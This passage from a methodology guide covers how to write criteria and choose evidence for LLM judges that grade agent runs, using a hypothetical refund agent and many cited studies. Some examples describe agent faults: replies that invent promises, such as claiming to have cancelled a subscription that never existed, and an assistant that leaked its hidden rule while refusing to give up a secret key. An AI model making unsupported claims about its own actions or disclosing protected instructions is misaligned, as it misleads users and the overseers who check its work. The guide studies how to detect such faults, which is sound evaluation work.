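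A pass-or-fail question about one property involves no trade-off, but the developer still needs to declare a rule for combining several verdicts. The question also needs a definition, because people can apply the same criterion differently. Pan and colleagues examined human ratings of paired answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They looked at 2,707 comparisons in which one answer was at least as good on all three and better on at least one. That answer was the rater's overall favourite in all but 0.6% of cases when they used the rater's own scores, but the exceptions rose to 28.8% when they used the average scores of three other raters. Some raters may have chosen a favourite first and scored the criteria to match, but the raters clearly had different ideas of what "helpful" or "truthful" required.

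### Whether judges apply the criterion

A judge may also fail to apply a clear criterion. You can test this by reversing the criterion and checking whether the verdict reverses too. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this with 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by clinicians. Mistral-7B wrote the reversed criteria, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the judge. Its verdict flipped as expected in only 16.8% of cases for answers from Gemma 7B and 32.2% for answers from Llama 3.1 8B. In a separate test, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion and reversed the answer, and the verdict flipped in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

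These models are small and dated, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current frontier judge. Some of the failures may also come from how the criteria were reversed. If "advises seeing a doctor" became "advises against seeing a doctor", an answer that didn't mention a doctor should fail both. Bagaria and colleagues checked the pairs by hand, but they don't report how many reversals were exact negations. The test is still easy to repeat on any judge, provided that someone writes the reversals carefully.

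Newer models can also misapply a negative criterion. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes a HealthBench criterion that an answer meets only if it does *not* ask the user for more information. Given an answer made up entirely of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the answer failed, then marked the criterion as met. Asking "Does the answer request more information?" and letting code convert a yes into a fail would remove the confusing negation.

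Judges also alter the standard in subtler ways. Peng and colleagues examined the mistakes strong models made as judges and found two common kinds. The first was accepting partial compliance. In one case, the criterion was that an assistant must not reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to hand over a secret key but revealed the hidden rule by citing it as the reason, and the judge passed the response because the assistant had refused. The second was adding requirements. When GPT-5.4 assessed coding runs, it often treated a condition as compulsory when it was optional or did not apply.

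Telling the judge to be strict doesn't reliably improve its accuracy. On coding runs, a prompt that demanded explicit and complete compliance raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. It is safer to state in the criterion what falls short and what isn't required.

#### Turning the scale upside down

The numbers on a scale can also affect the judgment. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested seven judges on five benchmarks. They kept the description of each level but reversed the numbers, so that on a five-point scale 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. Subtracting the new score from 6 converts it back to the normal scale. After this conversion, a judge that followed the descriptions would give the same rating either way, apart from its usual inconsistency. They measured that inconsistency by running the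 normal scale twice.

Reversing the scale caused more disagreement than repeating the judgment on the normal scale in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. On news summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when it repeated the judgment on the normal scale, but only 80.8% of the time when the scale was reversed. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. The way a developer numbers the levels can therefore change a judge's scores. People might well make mistakes on a reversed scale too, but the study had no human comparison.

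For six of the seven judges, the effect on the news summaries was smallest for consistency with the source article. It was largest for coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that a judge relies less on a standard of its own when it has a text to check against. Averaging the two directions improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons but doubled the cost. Kim and colleagues did not test pass-or-fail verdicts.

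### Clearer to judges, no closer to people

Han and Kim tested whether rewriting a rubric's clauses remedies disagreement among judges. Five judges from three companies each applied every clause to a set of development examples. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses that caused the most disagreement, using the judges' explanations but no human labels.

On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rewriting the same number of other clauses had almost no effect on agreement, so disagreement had been a good indicator of which clauses were unclear. But the judges' rank correlation with the experts who had rated the summaries did not improve. It was 0.501 before the rewrite and 0.494 after, a difference well within the margin of error. On medical conversations and on a set of dialogues, neither kind of agreement changed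 enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance.

When a clause is unclear, a model rewriting it without human labels cannot determine which reading the experts used, and its rewrite can make all the judges adopt the same wrong one. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found that human examiners split between two legitimate readings of a rubric for Thai law exams, while only one of 26 LLM judges leaned towards the minority reading. A developer who looked only at the judges would have seen a near-consensus and missed the split among the examiners.

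The comparison with experts in Han and Kim's study is limited because the experts worked from the original wording, so their ratings may reflect ambiguities that the rewrite removed. Three of the five judges were Claude models, like the editor. Still, it makes sense for the shop to use the judges' disagreements to find unclear clauses, then have whoever is responsible for the policy decide what those clauses mean. People should relabel the test examples after any change in meaning.

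### One criterion for the headphones reply

Suppose the shop's current instruction is "Rate the quality of the agent's reply". Part of what it wants to know is whether the agent promised the money at the right time. A criterion for that could read:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the return policy the agent read support what the reply says about when the money will arrive? |
| Pass | Every statement about timing follows from the policy. A reply that says nothing about timing also passes. |
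| Fail | A statement about timing does not follow from the policy, or the reply gives a time although the agent never opened the policy. |
| Ignore | Tone, length, the refund amount, the reason for accepting the return, and whether the reply should have mentioned timing. |
| Borderline pass | "Within a month." This is vague, but the policy guarantees it. |
| Borderline fail | "Within 10 days." The policy allows 10 *working* days, so this promises the money too soon. |
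| Cannot assess | The agent opened the policy, but its text is missing or incomplete in the material supplied. |

The "tomorrow" reply fails this criterion. The loyalty reply and the reply with no date both pass, because other questions cover their faults. Without the line about saying nothing, a judge might add a requirement to mention timing, like those Peng and colleagues found.

The borderline examples show where the line between pass and fail lies. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that defining a term can settle which meaning applies and still leave its boundary vague. For example, the wording above doesn't settle whether "within two weeks" passes. Ten working days is exactly two weeks, unless a public holiday falls in between. The shop could accept the phrase as ordinary speech or reject it as a promise it may break, but either way it should add the phrase to the examples.

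There is some evidence that examples help, though the effect varies by model. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) gave judges extra context and three scored essays, one each of high, medium and low quality. On word choice in one set of essays, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.452 to 0.554, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 0.547 to 0.507. They also found that more complex rubrics tended to reduce agreement with people, so a few borderline examples are probably better than a long list.

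#### Missing evidence

The "cannot assess" verdict needs a narrow definition. If the agent never opened the policy, it had no evidence for the date it gave, and the fault is in the run. If it did open the policy but the developer left the text out of the judge's prompt, the fault is in the evaluation. A judge told to use "cannot assess" whenever it is unsure would give both cases the same verdict, which could hide real failures.

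*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents software for rubric-based judging that includes this verdict. The user chooses how to score it, for example by leaving the criterion out or counting it as a failure. If 80 of 100 runs pass, 5 fail and the judge can't assess 15, the pass rate is 94% without those 15 and 80% if they count as failures. The shop should report the 15 separately and find out why the evidence was missing.

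#### Start from real runs

The first draft of a criterion will probably need revising once it is applied to real replies. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a practical guide for developers, advises reading examples and noting what went wrong before writing a detailed rubric. Reviewers who start with a checklist may overlook faults that aren't on it, and their idea of a good reply changes as they read. According to the guide, when people find an example hard to pass or fail, it's a sign that the definition needs work. A reply that two people at the shop judge differently under the timing criterion will often make a good borderline example.

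### Pass or fail, or a scale?

The shop could learn more from a scale than from a pass or fail. Promising the money a day early is less serious than promising it nine days early, but both would fail. The extra detail is useful only if the judge and the people who check it use the levels the same way.

In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), LLM judges and people assessed research reports against written criteria, and they agreed less when the criteria allowed partial credit. Agreement fell from 0.72–0.76 with two verdicts to 0.53–0.57 with three, on a measure that gives each verdict equal weight and has a maximum of 1. Some of that drop is expected, because it is harder to agree with three options than with two. Judges' ratings on a scale also vary when they rate the same response again. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) asked judges to rate the same response ten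 times, with some randomness in the model's output. At least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common rating.

Measuring only exact agreement can make graded scales look worse than they are. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash assess 100 chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only pass-or-fail criterion, and 38% to 58% of the time on four graded ones. But its graded scores were within one step of the reference 85% to 93% of the time. Its kappa for naturalness, a graded criterion, was 0.719 when near misses received credit, higher than its ordinary kappa of 0.642 for factual accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against reading this as a ranking of scale types, since the criteria measured different things.

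*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on agents' tool calls, argues for keeping a middle verdict. Its judges could return 0, 0.5 or 1. When the study converted these verdicts to pass or fail, the new ranking of the judges had almost no correlation with the old one (0.03). However, the conversion counted every 0.5 as correct, which rewarded the judges that hedged most. The result is a good reason not to convert three-level verdicts that way, but it doesn't show how the judges would have done if the prompt had asked for pass or fail.

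A stronger objection is that allowing only two verdicts can hide a real disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) considers items for which both yes and no are reasonable. A rater who must choose one can't show that the other was also acceptable. The paper suggests adding "maybe", with an instruction to use it only when both answers are reasonable. In its test on toxic comments, the judge chosen in the usual way, by agreement with forced choices, did 34% worse than the judge chosen by a method that took these items into account.

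A middle score is hard to act on because it can have several causes, and each needs a different response:

| Why neither pass nor fail seems right | What to do |
|---|---|
| The reply meets only part of the criterion | Say whether part is enough, or split the criterion |
| The judge lacks material it needs | Return "cannot assess" and supply the material |
| Both verdicts are reasonable under the wording | Have the shop decide, then add the case as an example |
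| The wording is clear but the case is difficult | Send it to a person |

For the headphones shop, pass or fail is still the better choice, with "cannot assess" as a separate verdict. During development, labellers should also have a "maybe" for cases the criterion's wording leaves open. Several pass-or-fail checks can provide much of the detail that a scale offers. hamel.dev gives the example of reporting that a reply includes four of five expected facts, instead of rating its accuracy from 1 to 5.

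A scale is still worth trying when the decision depends on degree, such as which failed replies to fix first. The shop can ask about severity separately, after the pass-or-fail verdict. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges and people agreed most on a 0–5 scale and least on a 0–10 scale, so it is safer to start with a short scale that describes each level.

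## Choosing the evidence each judge reads

A judge with a well-written criterion will still miss a fault that doesn't show in anything it reads. Suppose the headphones agent had skipped the eligibility check, refunded $102 anyway and sent the same sound reply. A judge that reads only the customer's message and the reply would get the same prompt for that run as for the sound one. Its verdicts might vary from call to call, but it would flag the two runs equally often. If E is the evidence the judge receives from a run, then

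when E(faulty run) = E(sound run), P(flag | faulty run) = P(flag | sound run)

A better model can't overcome this limit. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, link it to the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory which states that processing can't recover information missing from the input.

The wrong evidence causes trouble too. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a plausible but wrong document to check answers against, false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. (Both counts are high partly because they pool the complaints from three calls.) So the evidence base has to include whatever could reveal the fault and leave out whatever could sway the judge. For the headphones case, that comes to:

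| Judge | Show | Leave out | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The reply, and the order record, policy and refund result as the agent received them | Documents the agent never opened, and model replies written in advance | The judge needs the policy to see that "tomorrow" is wrong. An unopened document could make a lucky guess look supported. |
| Justification | The refund decision, the reason in the reply, the order and account records, and the policy in force on 2 April | Any label showing that the refund was correct, and reasons the agent never gave the customer | The judge needs the policy to see that loyalty is not a ground for a return. A "correct" label could make a bad reason look good enough. |
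| Responsiveness | The customer's message and the reply | The order record, the policy and the tool calls | With the policy in view, the judge could fill in the missing payment date itself, or fail the "tomorrow" reply for being false. |

The faithfulness judge doesn't get the customer's message because this reply makes sense without it. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, showing the judge the question neither improved detection nor reduced false complaints. The judge would need the message if the reply were just "Yes", since nobody can check that without knowing the question.

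### Four hundred runs with known faults

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) used 400 runs from a simulated support desk, much like the headphones shop, to test what judges miss. The agent is a fixed script that verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, makes a refund or passes the case to a person, and replies. It does all this correctly in 100 of the runs. For the other 300, software changed one step of a correct run and replayed the tool calls, so the fault in each run is known exactly, without human labels, and each faulty run has a correct original to compare it with.

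Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, served as two of the judges. One read only the request and the final reply and had to decide whether the reply resolved the case. The other read every step and had to check each one against the desk's procedure.

Recall alone can mislead here, because a judge that flags many sound runs will also flag many faulty ones. Mohammadi's main measure corrects for this:

paired discrimination = flag rate on the faulty runs − flag rate on the sound runs they came from

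A perfect judge has a paired discrimination of 1, and a judge that flags faulty runs just as often as their originals has a paired discrimination of 0. The reply-only judge flagged 25 of the 50 runs with an invented promise in the reply but also flagged 17 of the 50 originals, so it scored 0.50 − 0.34, or +0.16.

| Fault (50 runs each) | Reply changed? | Reply only: recall | Reply only: paired | Every step: recall | Every step: paired |
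|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Looked up the policy for a made-up product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunded without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunded the wrong amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Stopped early and sent a holding message | Yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
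| Added an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

The paired figures cover 251 of the 300 faults, because the originals of the other 49 were not among the 100 sound runs.

The reply-only judge's recall on the first four faults was 34% to 76%, but it flagged the originals just as often, so these figures don't show that it detected the faults. Its recall was highest for the two faults that occur only in refunds, because it often flagged refund replies whether or not anything was wrong. It flagged 23 of the 34 sound runs that ended in a refund and none of the 50 in which the order was too old, non-refundable or someone else's. In October, Mohammadi reran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model. Recall on these four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination was still zero.

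The step-checking judge caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of the 100 sound runs. (The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, which matters when faults are rare.)

But the step-checking judge caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises. The software had added one of four made-up sentences to each reply. The judge caught an apology with a voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three sentences only once in 42 runs. One reply ended by claiming that the agent had cancelled the customer's subscription, although no subscription appears in the record. The judge approved all six steps and passed the run with 92% confidence. It had all the evidence it needed, and its prompt listed unsupported claims among the faults to look for.

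### Both the evidence and the question matter

The two judges had different instructions and different evidence, so Mohammadi used the October rerun to test each set of instructions with each set of evidence. The rerun included the missing originals, which brought the number of sound runs to 141. The third and fourth columns below show paired discrimination.

| Evidence | Instruction | Four faults that leave the reply unchanged | Invented promises | Sound runs flagged |
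|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 0.00 | +0.14 | 23% |
| Reply only | Check each step | −0.01 | +0.18 | 16% |
| Every step | Judge the reply | +0.69 | +0.26 | 0% |
| Every step | Check each step | +1.00 | +0.18 | 0% |

Without the steps, neither instruction worked. (The −0.01 comes from one pair of identical prompts that got different verdicts.) With the steps, the instruction made a large difference for two of the faults. The judge that had to assess the reply flagged all 100 refunds made without a check or for the wrong amount. But it caught only 32 of the 50 lookups for a made-up product, and only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent never read the policy.

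The +0.69 also suggests that instructions alone may not keep a judge narrow. The judge was told to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to, but it flagged faults that were visible only in the steps. The prompt also included the full procedure and a list of all six faults, which may have encouraged this. Still, the result is a good reason not to show the responsiveness judge the tool calls. If it sees a skipped check, it may fail a reply that answers both questions.

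No combination did well on invented promises, and the differences between them could be due to chance. A separate question about the claims in the reply might do better, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

Any model would also get zero when judging an unchanged reply from the reply alone, because the prompts are identical. The other figures may not carry over, because they come from one simulated desk and a model that is small by current standards. An even smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, which gave it a recall of 99% and a paired discrimination of about zero.

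The scripted faults are also more clear-cut than real ones. Mohammadi let Qwen2.5 14B act as the agent in 60 more runs, and coded rules found 13 faulty runs, in all of which the agent stopped too early. The step-checking judge caught 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of the 50 scripted early stops in the same session. When this agent made a refund, its reply always gave the amount it had actually refunded, so a wrong amount would have appeared in the reply, where a judge could have seen it.

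### A stronger model is no substitute

Some faults leave traces in the reply, and a stronger model might pick up more of them. Kumar and colleagues tested this by asking three judges, whose prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17, whether a source document supported a claim. Human labels supplied the right answers. Without the source, the judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587, where 0.5 is chance. With the source, it was between 0.775 and 0.795, so even the worst judge with the source did much better than the best judge without it.

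In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't settle the question, though one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The reply sounded careful, and a judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate calls. The same judge flagged the answer once it could read the passages.

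Missing evidence does more damage if the agent revises its work in response to the judge. In another test, two small models wrote answers that met 84% of the requirements in their instructions. After the models revised using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, the answers met only 70%. Telling the models to revise without any feedback raised the figure to 87%. Most of the numerical predictions that Kumar and colleagues drew from their theory failed, so their measurements are more useful than the theory.

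### Records with gaps

A judge can have all the evidence it needs and still go wrong because another item in the prompt is incomplete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested a judge on answers that cited internet standards, using 48 standards that newer documents had replaced. The judge saw the title, date and abstract of both the old document and its replacement. Some prompts also included a line from a record of replacements. Shah and colleagues had deleted half of the record's entries, so the line wrongly described 24 of the old documents as still in force.

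This is how many of those 24 faults each judge caught:

| Judge | Both texts | Both texts and the incomplete record | The same, with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" barely helped. The warning worked much better for three of the four judges, but it also brought back false alarms. Forty-eight older documents were still valid because a newer one had updated them without replacing them. With the record, Gemini and GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged none of these. With the warning, they flagged 6 and 8 respectively, the same as when they had no record. They seem to have stopped using the record instead of weighing it against the texts.

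The headphones shop would have this problem if its document store labelled an outdated return policy "current". A judge might accept the label even if the prompt also included the new policy. Code should select the policy that applied on the date of the request and omit the label from the prompt.

### Full record or summary

Real runs can be very long, so it's tempting to give the judge a summary. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured what this does to verdicts that were right on the full record. They took runs from four agent benchmarks and hid part of each one in three ways:

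- merging several steps into one larger action
- showing only the result of work that the agent had delegated
- cutting the earlier history and keeping the recent steps.

Sheshanarayana and Goli tried seven models and four styles of judging. On average, the judges lost 31% of their correct verdicts when steps were merged or delegated, and 20% when the history was cut. A verdict counted as lost if the judge changed to a wrong one or gave no usable verdict. When the missing material was put back, the judges recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts, but they got wrong 5.2% of the cases they had judged correctly without it.

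Part of the loss came from inconsistent verdicts rather than missing evidence. In a follow-up with two of the models, asking again with the same reduced evidence recovered 23% to 33% of the lost verdicts. Restoring the order of the steps and the names of the tools, without their contents, recovered 34% to 54%, and restoring the exact record recovered 74% to 83%. A judge therefore needs a record of what the tools returned as well as which tools the agent called.

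The history test replaced the earlier steps with a marker that something was missing, so it doesn't show how well a judge would do with a carefully written summary. If the agent or another model writes the summary, it may leave out or obscure the fault, and the judge would then be evaluating the summary rather than the steps the agent took.

Selecting from the evidence is a safer way to shorten it. Kumar and colleagues found that the most relevant 11% of a source kept 98% of the full source's recall. Placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by only 2 to 5 points, so when in doubt it's better to include too much of the record than too little. For the headphones timing criterion, code could copy the policy's section on refunds word for word. The extract must keep any exceptions, such as a longer wait for certain cards. Code that cuts text at a fixed length can easily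 lose them, as happened with the guard in Im's tau2-bench study.

### Requiring quotes

A developer can also require the judge to quote the evidence for its verdict. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, present a system called RULERS that does this in three stages:

1. A model turns the rubric into a checklist, which the system then fixes so that every text faces the same one.
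2. The judge rates each item and supplies quotes with the numbers of the sentences they come from. Code checks that each quote appears word for word in its sentence.
3. A statistical model, fitted to 200 examples that people have scored, converts the ratings to the human scale.

The evidence a judge needs depends on the criterion. A sentence is enough to assess a factual point, but assessing how an argument is organised takes a paragraph. When no short quote could justify a judgment, the judge reports lower confidence or the system flags the item for a person to review.

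RULERS matched human scores better than four other methods in most tests on essays, summaries and short descriptions of data. The quotes may have contributed little to this result. When Hong and colleagues removed the evidence step, agreement with people fell by 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the margins of error were about as large as the drop. The tests used older models and included no agent runs.

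Quoting evidence seems to make judges more cautious. Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences in the source and required a citation for each complaint, which reduced the average number of false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88. In Sheshanarayana and Goli's test with merged steps, judges that gave a direct verdict got 15.8% of their previously correct verdicts wrong and gave no verdict on 0.7%. Judges that had to identify their evidence first got 10.6% wrong and gave no verdict on 24.0%. A judge should decline to answer when the evidence is missing, and the "cannot assess" verdict exists for that, but someone then has to deal with the unanswered cases.

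People can also check a verdict much faster. If the judge fails the "tomorrow" reply, it should quote "The money will reach you tomorrow" along with the policy's line about 10 working days. Code can confirm that both quotes are genuine, but not that the judge compared them correctly, since a judge could quote both lines and still pass the reply.

Some faults consist of something missing, so the judge has no line to quote that shows the fault. No line in the policy states that loyalty is irrelevant, and the reply with no payment date has no sentence about the date. In these cases, the judge can quote the unsupported reason or the unanswered question. Requiring a policy quote for every fail would push the judge to either pass the loyalty reply or cite an irrelevant line.

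### Reference answers

A reference answer, written in advance, clearly helps when a question has one right answer, as it did with the maths problems that GPT-4 graded. It can also make judges more consistent with each other. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a reference raised average agreement among 11 open models from 76.6% to 81.4%. Using five references instead of one raised accuracy only from 81.4% to 82.3%.

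A reference can make judging worse on open-ended tasks, because it is only one of many acceptable answers. Kumar and colleagues gave judges a correct reference summary of a news article. The summary alone was no better than no evidence, and adding it to the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a similar problem in grading short answers, where judges that rely only on references give low scores to correct answers missing from the references. Averaging several judges doesn't help, because they all make the same mistake.

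A reference can also make a bad answer look better than it is. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six models score pairs of answers. On ordinary pairs, a reference improved accuracy by between 0.6 and 4.7 points. Li and colleagues then told a model to rewrite the weaker answers to look more like the reference while keeping their meaning. On these pairs, the reference lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 4.5 points. The rewriting itself lowered accuracy more than the reference did. Without a reference, rewriting reduced DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 69.2% to 59.7%, and adding the reference reduced it further to 58.1%. Some of the rewritten answers may really have been better, which would make the judges look worse than they were.

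At the headphones shop, the policy and the order record are better evidence for the faithfulness judge than the sound reply would be as a reference. A judge comparing other replies with the sound one might fail a reply for leaving out the delivery date, which the customer never asked for. It might also pass the "tomorrow" reply because the rest of the wording is almost identical.

### The judge's own knowledge

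A judge also brings knowledge from its training. It needs some of this knowledge to understand the text and to work out that 15% of $120 is $18, but it can make mistakes when it uses what it knows in place of the evidence. Suppose the agent promises the money in "5 to 7 working days", a common period among online shops. A judge might pass this because it sounds normal, even though the shop's policy allows 10.

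Lee, Hwang and colleagues (*Judging Against the Reference*, 2026) tested whether judges grade by the reference answer they are given. They replaced the correct reference answers to quiz questions with wrong ones and told the judges to grade against the new reference, so an answer that matched it should pass even though it was false. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Some of the replacements were absurd. With plausible ones, its accuracy fell only to 77.1%. Detailed instructions and worked examples didn't solve the problem.

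Newer models do much better at this. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points in every test. Reasoning also seems to help. On the science questions, the non-reasoning version of Qwen3 30B lost 49 points and the reasoning version lost 14. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that the risk may not disappear with stronger models, but its direct evidence about judging comes from GPT-4o and a small set of examples. Its concern about GPT-5.2 is based on other tasks.

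The prompt should state what the judge may use its own knowledge for. The faithfulness judge may use it to understand language and do simple arithmetic, but should take every fact about the shop from the supplied evidence. The justification judge should take its rules only from the policy. If the policy appears to break consumer law, the judge should report that in a separate field that doesn't affect the verdict, since the shop would want to know. The responsiveness judge needs ordinary knowledge to recognise that "by the 16th" answers a question about when the money will arrive.

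Lee and colleagues' method is also a quick way to test a new judge. A tester can change "10 working days" to "20 working days" in the judge's copy of the policy and give the judge the sound reply again. The reply now promises the money too soon, so the faithfulness judge should fail it. If the judge still passes the reply, it isn't relying on the policy in its prompt.

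## Giving each property its own judge

The headphones shop now has three questions to ask about each run and knows what evidence each one needs. It could put all three in one prompt and ask for three verdicts, which is called joint judging, or give each question its own call to the model, which is called isolated judging. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations recommends isolated judging, with a separate judge for each dimension. The experiments support this advice for long records and small judges. On short texts with newer judges, they show little difference in accuracy, and the best reason for separate calls is that each one can have its own evidence.

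### Three changes in one

A developer who replaces "Rate the quality of the reply" with three separate judges makes three changes at once:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Split the standard | One question about overall quality | Three questions in one prompt, with three verdicts |
| Split the calls | Three questions in one prompt | Three prompts with the same evidence and one question each |
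| Split the evidence | Every prompt contains the whole run | Each prompt contains only what its question needs |

The first change removes the unstated trade-offs in a single overall verdict without extra calls. The third depends on the second because a single prompt can't include the policy for the faithfulness question and leave it out for the responsiveness question. Telling the judge to ignore the policy may not work, as Mohammadi's support-desk test suggested.

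The experiments below test the second change by itself. They compare one call with several, using the same criteria and the same evidence.

### How one question affects another

The best-known risk of joint judging is the halo effect, in which one impression affects every score. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in human raters in 1920. A joint judge that has found the "tomorrow" promise false might also fail the reply for responsiveness, even though the reply answers both of the customer's questions. It might pass the loyalty reply on all three properties because the reply is friendly.

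Scoring criteria together can also move their scores apart. In an example from *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the task was to fill in the term for managing ethical issues through company policies, and the answer was "business ethics management", with no citation. When Qwen3-14B scored one criterion per call, it gave the answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support. In a joint call, comprehension rose to 4 and factual support fell to 2. In the separate call for factual support, the judge accepted the idea as accurate and marked the answer down only for the missing citation and definition. In the joint call, it marked the answer down for having no factual evidence at all. The paper calls it "rubric interference" when the verdict on one criterion depends on which others are in the prompt.

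One possible cause is that a joint judge analyses the criteria one after another, so its analysis of the first is part of its input when it writes about the second. In a language model, attention weights control how much each earlier word influences the next one. The researchers measured these weights in ten samples, counting only attention to the criteria and the analyses. While Qwen3-14B was writing about the second criterion, 17% of this attention went to its analysis of the first. Attention weights don't reliably explain why a model reached a verdict, but they show that the earlier analysis can affect the later one.

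Judging several properties at once is also harder when the record is long. To check whether a coding agent ran the tests before it saved its changes, a judge may have to find two lines among tens of thousands of words. With five criteria in the prompt, it has to do five such searches and report all the results in one reply.

### Changed verdicts and wrong verdicts

The interference study tested four open models on three sets of answers, including HealthBench, which has up to ten criteria per conversation. There, Qwen3-32B, the largest model, gave the same full set of verdicts in both modes for only 36% of the test conversations. Its verdicts were otherwise consistent, agreeing at least 98% of the time when it judged the same prompt again.

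The 36% makes the problem look bigger than it is. Between the two modes, 88.7% of the individual verdicts stayed the same. If each verdict has an 88.7% chance of staying the same, independently of the others, all ten will do so only 0.887¹⁰, or 30%, of the time. The researchers also tried joint calls with fewer criteria, and compared Qwen3-32B's verdicts with its verdicts from separate calls:

| Criteria in the joint call | Individual verdicts unchanged | Full sets unchanged |
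|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.5% | 79.6% |
| 4 | 88.2% | 60.0% |
| 8 | 88.4% | 35.0% |

For this model on this task, each verdict was about as likely to change with one other criterion in the prompt as with seven, so the middle column barely moves. The last column falls mostly because more criteria mean more verdicts that could change. The number of criteria mattered more on ResearchQA, a set of scientific answers scored from 0 to 4, where the share of unchanged scores fell from 84% with two criteria to 76% with four or eight.

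Other changes to the prompt had a similar effect. Reordering the criteria in a joint call changed 10% of Qwen3-32B's HealthBench verdicts, and adding unrelated criteria from other conversations changed 11%. Some of the interference may therefore come from the general sensitivity to prompt wording that Yagubyan found.

None of these figures measures accuracy. When a verdict differs between the two modes, either one could be right. The closest thing to an accuracy test in the study is a comparison with GPT-4.1, which the researchers used as a reference judge on HealthBench:

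| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4.1, separate calls | Agreement with GPT-4.1, joint call |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% |

Separate calls did slightly better for the two larger models and worse for the two smaller ones. This is weak evidence for either mode, because GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes and the test set was only a tenth of the study's 500 HealthBench conversations.

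The researchers also trained each model to make its joint verdicts match its separate ones. For Qwen3-8B, the share of HealthBench verdicts that matched rose from 81.9% to 87.4%, but the share of its joint verdicts that agreed with GPT-4.1 fell from 77.3% to 73.1%. If GPT-4.1 is a fair guide, the training made the joint verdicts less accurate.

### Large losses on long coding runs

Peng and colleagues compared the modes using human labels. They took a fifth of their benchmark and had six models judge it with one criterion per call, then with several. This table shows how balanced accuracy changed, in points, for three of the models:

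| Judge | Research reports, 2 per call | Research reports, 4 per call | Coding runs, 2 per call | Coding runs, 4 per call | Coding runs, 5 per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −1.7 | −1.1 | −20.0 | −31.3 | −19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.6 | −1.9 | −8.9 | −26.0 | −31.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | +0.3 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −23.0 | −35.4 |

On the research reports, which average about 7,000 tokens, judging several criteria in one call reduced accuracy only slightly. On the coding runs, which are about seven times as long, all six models lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria. Chance variation can't explain losses this large, because when three of the models repeated their single-criterion judgments of the coding runs, the standard deviation of their scores was less than one point.

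The exact sizes are much less certain. The sample had about 170 coding criteria, and if the proportion unmet was the same as in the whole benchmark, only about 29 were unmet. Balanced accuracy gives those 29 as much weight as all the others together, so a few mistakes on them can move the score by many points. That may be why Kimi K2.6 did better with five criteria per call than with four.

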